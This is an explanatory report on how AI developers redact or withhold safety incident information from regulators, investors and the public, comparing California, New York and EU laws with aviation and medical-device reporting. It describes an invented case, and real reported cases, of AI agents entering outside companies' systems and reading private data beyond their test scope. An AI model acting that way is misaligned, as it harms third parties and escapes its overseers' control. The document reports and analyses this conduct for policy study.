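# Redaction and selective disclosure in AI safety reporting to regulators and investors

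## How safety information gets withheld

Companies that build AI systems have information that outsiders do not, such as how a model behaved in tests, what went wrong during a trial and how close a failure came to hurting someone. Some of this information reaches government agencies, shareholders or the public, often in different versions. Redaction is the most visible cause of these differences. A company redacts a document by removing marked passages and releasing the rest, so readers can see that something is missing. Selective disclosure is the broader practice of choosing which facts to release, to whom and when, with or without a visible sign that other facts exist.

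Redaction and selective disclosure can both be legitimate. A precise account of how a model broke into a server could help the next attacker, and a company that expects a fine for every admission will admit less. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, and concludes that a single system rarely serves both to learn from failures and to hold companies accountable, because these aims require conflicting design choices.

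### Three audiences and their documents

Safety regulators receive incident reports. Under California's SB 53 (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most computationally demanding general-purpose models. The largest of them must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, by default every three months. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty to report "serious incidents".

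Investors receive securities filings: a prospectus before a company first sells shares to the public, then annual and quarterly reports. Each has a "risk factors" section on what could harm the company. Anyone can read these filings, but companies write them for people making investment decisions.

The public receives company posts and evaluation reports. Evaluation reports, which developers usually publish as "system cards", describe what a developer tested before releasing a model and what it found. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish at least a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model.

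Some researchers recommend giving different audiences different levels of detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers publish high-level summaries of sensitive governance matters, such as which employees can use unreleased models, and give the details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels.

### Six ways of withholding

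A reader who has only the document can spot marked redactions, vague wording, and totals given in place of individual cases. Silent omissions and confidential submissions leave no trace in the document, and delays are visible only if it includes the relevant dates.

*Marked redaction* shows readers where information was removed and sometimes why. When a developer redacts a public document required by SB 53, it must describe the character of the redaction and justify it as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, though readers still have to take the justification on trust.

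That duty applies only to redactions. In *silent omission*, a developer leaves information out when it writes a summary, so it has redacted nothing and its readers see no sign that anything is missing. Some omissions could still break the law, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Outsiders mostly find omissions by comparing documents. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the draft prospectus that the AI developer Anthropic had prepared by September 2026 called safety work "resource-intensive" without giving a figure for it. That same month, Anthropic said publicly that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety work in a sample week in July. The two are different measures, but someone who read only the draft would have seen no figure for safety work.

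Developers may also leave out incidents because they never detected them. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies "dark figure", criminology's term for unrecorded crimes, to AI incidents that developers do not publish. Its example is OpenAI, whose monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the training or test runs behind two cases it reported. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer missed an incident or withheld it.

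*Delay* is harder to classify, since every report takes some time to write. The useful measure is notification delay, the time between a developer finding an incident and telling the affected party, a regulator or the public. Readers need both dates to calculate it. Sometimes outside evidence supplies an earlier date than the developers did. *Deviant Machines* recounts that a dataset from the research organisation Transluce moved the date of the earliest known activity of this kind by AI agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025, before any incident that developers had disclosed.

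*Aggregation* combines individual cases into totals. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents in anonymised and aggregated form. Readers will know that the totals come from individual reports, but not which developer filed them, and they may be unable to tell five different failures from one failure that happened five times.

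A disclosure that uses *generic wording* has nothing redacted, but it would read the same whether or not anything had happened. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is by matching AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved. In 845 cases, the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. The company left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases and edited it without adding anything about that risk in another 44%. It named the technology, product or harm involved in only 2.7%, and reported the incident itself in 1.2%. The incidents come from databases that depend on press coverage, so the figures miss any that journalists never heard of. The figures also exclude private developers, which is a large gap because OpenAI alone accounts for more recorded incidents than any company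 in the sample except Alphabet.

In a *confidential submission*, a company gives a document to one recipient and withholds it from everyone else. California collects critical safety incident reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The public therefore cannot tell whether a developer filed a report or had nothing to file. Confidential submission can also delay disclosure to investors. Anthropic submitted its listing documents confidentially in June 2026, and they became public only in October, though Reuters saw and described a draft in between.

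### One invented incident, three versions

In this invented case, a US-listed developer is testing how well an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can find weaknesses in a practice network. Someone has set the network up wrongly and left it open to the internet. On 3 March the agent finds a password that a freight company employee once posted online, enters the company's real server and reads 2,400 customer records over six hours. An engineer notices on 9 March, checks the logs and finds that agents had also entered the server twice in February, and that automated monitoring had covered only one test run in five.

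The developer's lawyers first ask whether California requires a report. It probably doesn't. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident covers death or bodily injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that threatens more than 50 people or a billion dollars of damage), and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises such a risk. A quiet break-in at a freight company fits none of these. *Deviant Machines* similarly finds that nearly all the real incidents it covers appear to fall outside the enacted text, though it leaves the verdict on any single one to separate legal analysis.

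Suppose the developer files a report anyway, to be safe. The statute requires four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer keeps its statement to two sentences. It then writes a post for its website and, in May, a quarterly filing for investors.

| In the developer's own records (invented) | Regulator's form, 23 March | Public post, 14 April | Securities filing, May |
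|---|---|---|---|
| An agent entered an outside company's system | Yes | Yes | Only as something that "could" happen |
| It did so on 3 March | Yes | "Recently" | No |
| An engineer found out on 9 March | No | No | No |
| A network error left the test open to the internet | No | Yes | No |
| The agent read 2,400 customer records | No | "Limited data" | No |
| Agents had entered twice in February | No | No | No |
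| Monitoring covered one run in five | No | No | No |
| The freight company learned of it on 20 March | No | Yes, without the date | No |

Every entry in the last three columns could be true. The regulator's version gives the date but omits the cause, which appears in the public version without the date. The developer notified the freight company 11 days after discovery, the regulator after 14 and the public after 36, but nobody outside the developer can calculate these delays because no version gives the date of discovery. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from that date. The statute's four fields do not include it, although the office could ask for it. In June the developer releases the model with a system card that blacks out the freight company's name, and the next January the incident is counted in a statewide total. Someone who collected these two documents and the three earlier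 versions would still not learn what happened in February.

Real filings can be more candid than the invented one. According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, Anthropic told prospective investors that four of its models had hacked into third-party systems, and that one of them had gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. The disclosure came with the usual language about events that could "adversely affect" the business. News coverage of filings is also selective. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* described access to third-party systems as something the models could do, although NDTV reported that it had already happened.

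### When a fact is material

Whether the developer may leave its incident out of the May filing depends largely on whether the incident is material. A fact is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable investor deciding whether to buy, keep or sell a security.

The materiality test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders had been told before voting to sell their company. A lower court had counted as material any fact that a shareholder "might" consider important. The justices thought that was too loose and required a "substantial likelihood" that the fact would matter to a reasonable shareholder, and that disclosing it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The fact need not have changed anyone's vote. The justices also worried that under a lower bar, managers afraid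 of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". That worry still applies to filings like Anthropic's, where risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for its rival SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Courts later applied the materiality standard for shareholder votes to securities trades as well. Under the model jury instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, jurors judge materiality by the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission, not in hindsight.

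Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* summarises the case of Matrixx, a drug company that withheld a handful of reports of customers losing their sense of smell after using its cold remedy. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the reports could be material to investors even though they did not show a statistically significant link to the remedy.

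For the invented developer, the answer would depend on its size and on what happened in February. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Amazon had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple in 12 of 72. One explanation they offer is that no single incident matters much to investors in companies that large. Three break-ins that a limited monitoring system failed to catch would be harder to dismiss than one, because they are relevant to every test the developer runs.

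Under this reasoning, the problems of the freight company's customers count only if they end up costing the developer money. This standard is called *financial materiality*, and US securities law uses it. *Impact materiality* would require companies to disclose risks to the people their activities affect, even when the company itself loses nothing. *Double materiality* requires companies to disclose both kinds of risk.

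### Measuring what investors think of the news

Materiality is a legal judgment about a hypothetical investor. An event study looks at what actual investors did. It measures how far a share price moved around a piece of news, compared with how far it would have been expected to move anyway. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard account, and its core is a subtraction:

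abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The expected return usually comes from the "market model", a straight line fitted to the past returns of the share and the whole market over a period such as the 120 trading days before the event. Suppose the invented developer's shares fall 3% on the day of its public post. The wider market also falls that day, and the model predicts a 1% fall for this share. The abnormal return is −3% − (−1%) = −2%.

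One such number is weak evidence, since a share can easily move 2% on a day without news. Researchers therefore average over many events, and MacKinlay warns that in small samples one or two firms can drive the result. Researchers also choose an event window, the days over which they measure the price movement. It normally includes the day after the announcement, in case the news came out after trading closed, and it may include earlier days in case the news leaked.

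The method works for withheld information only when the withholding has a public date and the company's shares are publicly traded. A marked redaction has a date because it appears in a filed document, but a silent omission has none until somebody exposes it. The method also can't be applied to private developers, because they have no public share price.

### Where the disagreement lies

People disagree about how much AI developers should disclose about safety, and to whom. Some want developers to report fully but confidentially to a regulator, arguing that they will be more candid if competitors, attackers and people who might sue cannot read the reports. Others want incident reports published so that independent researchers and the people at risk can use them. A third group would rely on investor disclosure rules, which already require listed companies to reveal material risks and expose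 them to lawsuits if they mislead investors.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Relying on investors makes sense if markets penalise silence and incidents affect share prices. Confidential reporting is easier to defend if redactions protect real secrets rather than just embarrassing details, and if regulators get warnings to the right people in time. Publication helps only to the extent that the published account is complete. All three approaches require someone outside the company who can check its account against its records, and nobody could do that in the invented case.

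## What AI incident laws keep confidential

California and the EU require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain failures to a government office. New York and Illinois will do the same from the start of 2027. Individual reports are confidential in California, New York and the EU. The public instead gets documents that developers write for publication and, in California and New York, an annual summary of incidents that doesn't name the developers.

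### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large.

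Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires frontier developers of every size to report critical safety incidents. A developer must file the four-item form with the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one, it is unclear whether a developer that has warned the police must also file with the office.

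A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. Early reports are often incomplete, and a developer that files on day 14 and finds the cause on day 20 may never tell the office.

The office must then review the report, but it can choose whether to review incident reports from members of the public. The section sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the office to investigate or reply. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

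After that, the office or the state's Attorney General may send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but neither has to. Before sending it, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. These recipients are all public bodies, so a company whose server an AI agent had entered would not receive the report this way.

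That company could not request a copy either, because the state's public-records law exempts the whole report, not just its sensitive passages, and the exemption has no end date. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such limits, and the California Legislature reasoned that these reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The second reason no longer applies once the response is over, but the report stays exempt. The developer can still publish what it filed.

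The last step is an anonymised annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, required from 1 January 2027. It covers the incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report, so a warning from the public that the office chose not to review will not appear in it. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In August 2026, before the first report was due, the state's online register of agency reports listed none as filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

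The annual report could also omit incidents that developers report elsewhere. The office may designate a federal rule as equivalent to California's, and a developer can then comply with the federal rule instead, even if it does not require any report to California.

The summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send the office are more restricted than incident reports. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them, and the provision on sending reports to other officials doesn't mention them. The summaries are due every quarter unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

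Earlier versions of the bill would have given the public more information. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the session ended, legislators responded to opposition by replacing public disclosure of developers' risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries. They also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

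The same round of changes limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm. Under the enacted definition, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned) unless someone dies or is injured as a result. Only the category for models that deceive their developer requires no harm, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. Most near misses therefore never enter the confidential system.

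### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and its definition of a critical safety incident covers the same four kinds of event (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). Reports go to DIGIT, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The form has the same four items as California's (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026).

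The largest difference is the deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of the second test, a developer can't delay its report by prolonging its investigation. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record when they learned the relevant facts and who assessed them. Those records would show whether a report was late, but they stay with the company.

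New York also requires a warning within 24 hours when danger is imminent. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report. California's wording leaves unclear whether an urgent warning there replaces the standard report.

DIGIT has more freedom than its Californian counterpart to share what it receives. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. When sharing them, it may consider trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must. Both the originals and the copies are exempt from New York's public-records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through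 an existing platform for financial regulation. This would let more officials compare reports but would not give the public access.

New York is also more likely to learn of an incident if a federal rule takes over, because developers that report under a designated federal rule must send DIGIT a copy at the same time. Developers need the office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. According to the National Law Review, current state guidance makes each summary due within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

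DIGIT's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028, a year after California's. Besides anonymised totals, it must include recommended changes to the law and any other information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. The statute requires DIGIT to send the report to the governor and legislative leaders. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a radio station's account of a state announcement from September 2026, calls the report public.

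New York's registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, but the duty to register begins only when the act takes effect. *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) will then bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. It must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders will at least know which large companies the reporting rules cover.

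Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor could check a developer's claims against its internal records, which a government office that receives only a short form cannot do. How much the audits help the public depends on whether anyone publishes the findings. The Paypers gives neither a reporting deadline nor a confidentiality rule for Illinois.

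### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

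Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Once the rules for these systems apply, their providers must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

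In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition covers many events that California's leaves out. An incident in which a model caused €10 million of property damage and injured nobody could qualify in the EU but would fall far short of California's billion-dollar threshold.

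The Code of Practice for general-purpose models specifies what "without undue delay" means. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, summarises the code's incident rules in a comparison of developers. Signatories must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must keep the documentation for at least five years. They must also check press reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they have not detected themselves, and give users and other outsiders a way to report incidents.

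These reports cover much more than California's four items. They include a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the developer's fixes and a root cause analysis. Because the developer must also send regular updates, it has to report a cause it finds on day 20, which it could keep to itself in California.

The institute's comparison found no information on frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal incident response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, so the finding concerns what outsiders could see. The comparison's latest entries date from October 2025, before California's law took effect.

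Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep information they obtain under the act confidential to protect trade secrets, inspections and investigations, and public and national security. Unlike the state laws, it does not exempt whole reports. People can still request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules, and the Commission can refuse where disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours release. An outsider might therefore obtain part of a report, but would have to successfully challenge each withheld passage to get the rest.

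The AI Office also receives each signatory's safety framework and, for each model, a report on its risks and safeguards. Signatories must publish summarised versions of both only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code's publication rule doesn't cover incident reports, and neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires a public annual total. The EU's regulator should therefore learn more about each incident than California's regulator does, but the European public may learn less than the Californian public.

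| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | EU high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What triggers a report | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same four categories | Serious incident | Serious incident |
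| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Up to 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most urgent cases |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services; other officials at its or the Attorney General's discretion | DIGIT; other government bodies at its discretion | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority, which notifies the Commission |
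| Can a public-records request reach it? | No | No | Possibly in part | Depends partly on national law |
| What appears later | Anonymised annual report, first due 1 January 2027 | Anonymised annual report, first due 1 January 2028 | No required incident summary | No required incident summary |

### Redacted passages in published documents

Exemptions from records laws cover what developers send to the government. Separate rules cover the documents developers publish themselves, and these are the same in California and in the New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026). A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models and responds to incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30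 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need to list only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can put this information in a system card.

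A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A framework might set a test score above which a model gets extra protection against hackers, and the developer might black out that score. An acceptable note might read, "We removed one numerical threshold because publishing it would help attackers judge which safeguards are active." Readers would then know what kind of information is missing and could question whether attackers would benefit from it. Readers would learn far less from "Removed for security reasons," though a developer could argue that any more detail would itself create a risk.

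Neither statute requires a developer to get approval before redacting. The five-year rule preserves the original, so an investigator or a court could later compare it with the published version. But the rule covers only redacted information, so it doesn't require a developer to keep a troubling result that it left out of a summary without disclosing the omission. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still apply, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

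New York's version leaves slightly less room for vague wording. It requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while California's requires them to describe only how the developer "approaches" it. A developer that has to give details has more to redact, and so more redactions to explain. The EU's Code lets signatories remove sensitive material from their published summaries without marking or justifying each removal. Readers should therefore be able to see where an American framework has been redacted, but they may not be able to tell that material is missing from a European summary.

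### What an outsider can learn

An annual total can show whether reported incidents are becoming more common. If California's first report counts four incidents and its second counts seven, the rise could mean that models are causing more harm, that more companies have crossed the computing threshold, or that developers have become better at detecting incidents. A reader would need to know how many developers the law covered each year. New York's published list will help with that, although it includes only large developers.

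A total of zero might be the most informative, because it would mean that the office had reviewed no incidents from any developer that year, so no company had reported one. A company could still have had an incident but missed it, decided that the definition didn't cover it, or broken the law by not reporting it.

When totals are above zero, the small number of developers makes it harder for agencies to keep filers anonymous. If only two or three companies could have filed and one has already announced an incident, readers may be able to guess who filed the rest. To protect anonymity, an agency may have to publish less detail, for instance by leaving out the type of incident or whether it involved internal use.

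An outsider can't check an individual report using totals, even detailed ones. Checking a report requires comparing what the developer told the government with the developer's own records. Under the California and New York reporting rules, the public sees neither, and the government routinely sees only the report.

The Institute for Law & AI explains that any employee in California who reasonably believes a developer failed to report a critical safety incident can tell the authorities and is legally protected from retaliation. SB 53 does not give this protection to contractors and outside evaluators, even though developers often rely on them for safety testing. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report an incident, though an employee can also sue. Reports that employees make under SB 53's own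 whistleblower provisions are also exempt from public-records requests, and from January 2027 the Attorney General will publish information about them only in anonymised, aggregated form.

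## The case for confidential reporting to regulators

Keeping incident reports confidential may help the government learn more, because developers would have good reason to put less in reports that would become public. They could tell a trusted body things they would never publish, such as exactly how a model broke into a server or what an unfinished model can do.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a reporting system along these lines. Three of the ten authors did the work while at Google DeepMind, which the system would cover. Government bodies would receive the most information, including details of planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive a narrower set of information about test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards. A developer would see its rivals' reports only if it contributed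 its own. The general public would get no new access.

The proposal depends heavily on who receives the reports. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients that can keep secrets, understand the technical material, act on what they learn and stay impartial. They acknowledge that governments would need considerable time and talent to build this capacity.

### Attackers, competitors and third parties

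Some incident reports would be useful to criminals. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report events such as a model finding a previously unknown software flaw or getting into a network without permission. Publishing a full account before the flaw is fixed would reveal the method to everyone. Wei and Heim add that developers can patch a security flaw, whereas failures in a model's own behaviour are probabilistic and harder to fix. A published prompt that makes a model misbehave might therefore keep working for a long time. However, an attacker could still steal the government's copy of a confidential report.

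Reports can also reveal trade secrets, since explaining a failure may require explaining how the developer trained the model. Kolt and colleagues would let other developers read about the hazardous behaviour but not about the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. If a developer can easily separate the two, trade secrecy is a reason to redact passages but a poor reason to withhold a whole report. Safety information and trade secrets sometimes overlap, however. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also improves the product.

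Gailmard, Spence and colleagues are more suspicious of trade secrecy in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They say industry uses it to shield information that regulators may need. This also supports a confidential channel, because a regulator can more easily demand trade secrets when competitors won't see them.

Confidentiality may also be needed to protect third parties. In the invented incident, a public report naming the freight company would point other attackers to it and might expose the customers whose records the agent read. Investigators need those details, but the public mostly doesn't. The freight company needs them before anyone else, so protecting third parties can't justify keeping it uninformed.

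An editor can cut attack methods, trade secrets and names from a report before publishing it. Editing can less easily address the fear of punishment, which may keep someone from writing the report at all.

### Whether protection makes people more candid

The candour argument matters most for near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Outsiders are unlikely to discover a harmless mistake, so a safety body learns of it only if someone reports it voluntarily.

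Wei and Heim find that fear of liability is among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for a lawsuit, though they might not actually do so. Companies that expect their records to be used in court may also keep fewer, which would leave investigators with less evidence. Kolt and colleagues similarly worry that developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose the results.

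US health care already has a protection of this kind. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and doctors can voluntarily send information about errors to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that analyse it to improve care. People suing a hospital generally can't obtain what it prepared for such an organisation. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's original medical records, though, so an injured patient can still use the underlying facts. We can't tell from the law's existence alone how much more hospitals report because of it.

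In 1968 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began granting immunity to people involved in near midair collisions that they reported. The agency called the reporting successful, though it was judging its own policy. It ended the immunity on 31 December 1971, according to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972). Hansard (1971), the record of the UK Parliament, shows a minister rejecting a similar trial because he saw no evidence that discipline deterred pilots from reporting. The MP who proposed it replied that air traffic controllers had told him discipline deterred them.

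### NASA's aviation reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

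The FAA wanted a national reporting system, but the pilots' union told it, "you cannot be the recipient of the information", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA enforces aviation rules and can punish pilots, so NASA, which can't, took on collecting the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clarify something. If the report describes a continuing hazard, they send an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can fix the problem. Staff send the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter as proof of filing. They then remove the remaining identifying details and destroy the original, so NASA has no name to hand over later. NASA says ASRS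 has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The FAA also gives up some of its power to punish. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years, and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of committing it or becoming aware of it. Crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence don't qualify. Pilots therefore have a personal incentive to report mistakes quickly.

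ASRS has received over 2.3 million reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, up from about 400 when it began. Electronic filing has made reporting easier, so the growth isn't a clean measure of candour. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake the pavement for an area in use.

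NASA also puts selected reports in a searchable public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter. ASRS therefore keeps the reporter's identity secret but publishes much of what happened, while California's law keeps both confidential. The success of ASRS is good evidence for protecting people who report mistakes, but much weaker evidence for keeping the mistakes confidential.

The system has limits. NASA calls the number of accidents it has prevented "unknowable". Only selected reports get a full analysis, and NASA can't order anyone to correct a hazard. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns against treating the number of reports as a valid statistic, because a rise may only mean that more people chose to report. When Linda Connell directed the system, she told InvestigateWest that it had been "flat-funded since 1997" while reports reached record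 numbers.

### Why the aviation model may not transfer

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, modelled on ASRS. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined when federal auditors examined it in 2022, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it ineffective. An independent operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to attract wide participation.

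Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would suit AI either. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. General-purpose AI can also cause harm in many industries, so a single group of specialists would struggle to analyse every report.

ASRS also mainly receives reports from individuals, often about their own mistakes, while AI incident laws require companies to report on their own products. A pilot who reports gets personal protection from the FAA, and most aviation incidents don't lead to liability anyway, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes. An AI developer that reports a break-in may be describing a crime against another company whose customers could sue. Wei and Heim found little research on how anonymity affects reporting by companies that are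 legally required to report, so the survey of physicians and the experience of pilots are indirect evidence at best.

Companies can also mislead a regulator directly. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that answered the US road safety regulator's requests with misleading language and denied that defects existed. One later recalled vehicles over the problems the regulator had identified. The carmakers exploited unclear rules about which documents they had to hand over, and a promise of confidentiality wouldn't have made those rules clearer.

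### The medical device reports doctors could not see

For about two decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a reporting system that gave it far more information than doctors had. Manufacturers normally have to report injuries and malfunctions individually, and the reports appear in a public database called MAUDE. From 1997, a programme called alternative summary reporting let some manufacturers send the FDA periodic summaries of familiar problems instead. These went into a separate database that the public couldn't search. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE.

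The programme was meant to save time. In Kaiser Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a former FDA official recalled that about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many of them so alike that the work was "mind-numbing". Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the programme let staff concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

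The programme began with a few devices, which the FDA listed publicly. The agency eventually granted 108 exemptions, and by the time Kaiser Health News investigated, it would not provide a complete list. Manufacturers reported at least 1.1 million incidents to the non-public database from 2016 onwards. When the FDA released the old data in June 2019, Lupkin (2019), in *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database*, counted 5.7 million incidents, while MedTech Dive put the total at more than six million.

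Reports on surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, show how misleading the public database had become. In 2016 the database contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA held nearly 10,000 more outside it. Over the eight years to 2018, about 56,000 of nearly 110,000 reports on staplers and their staples were not public, according to Kaiser Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

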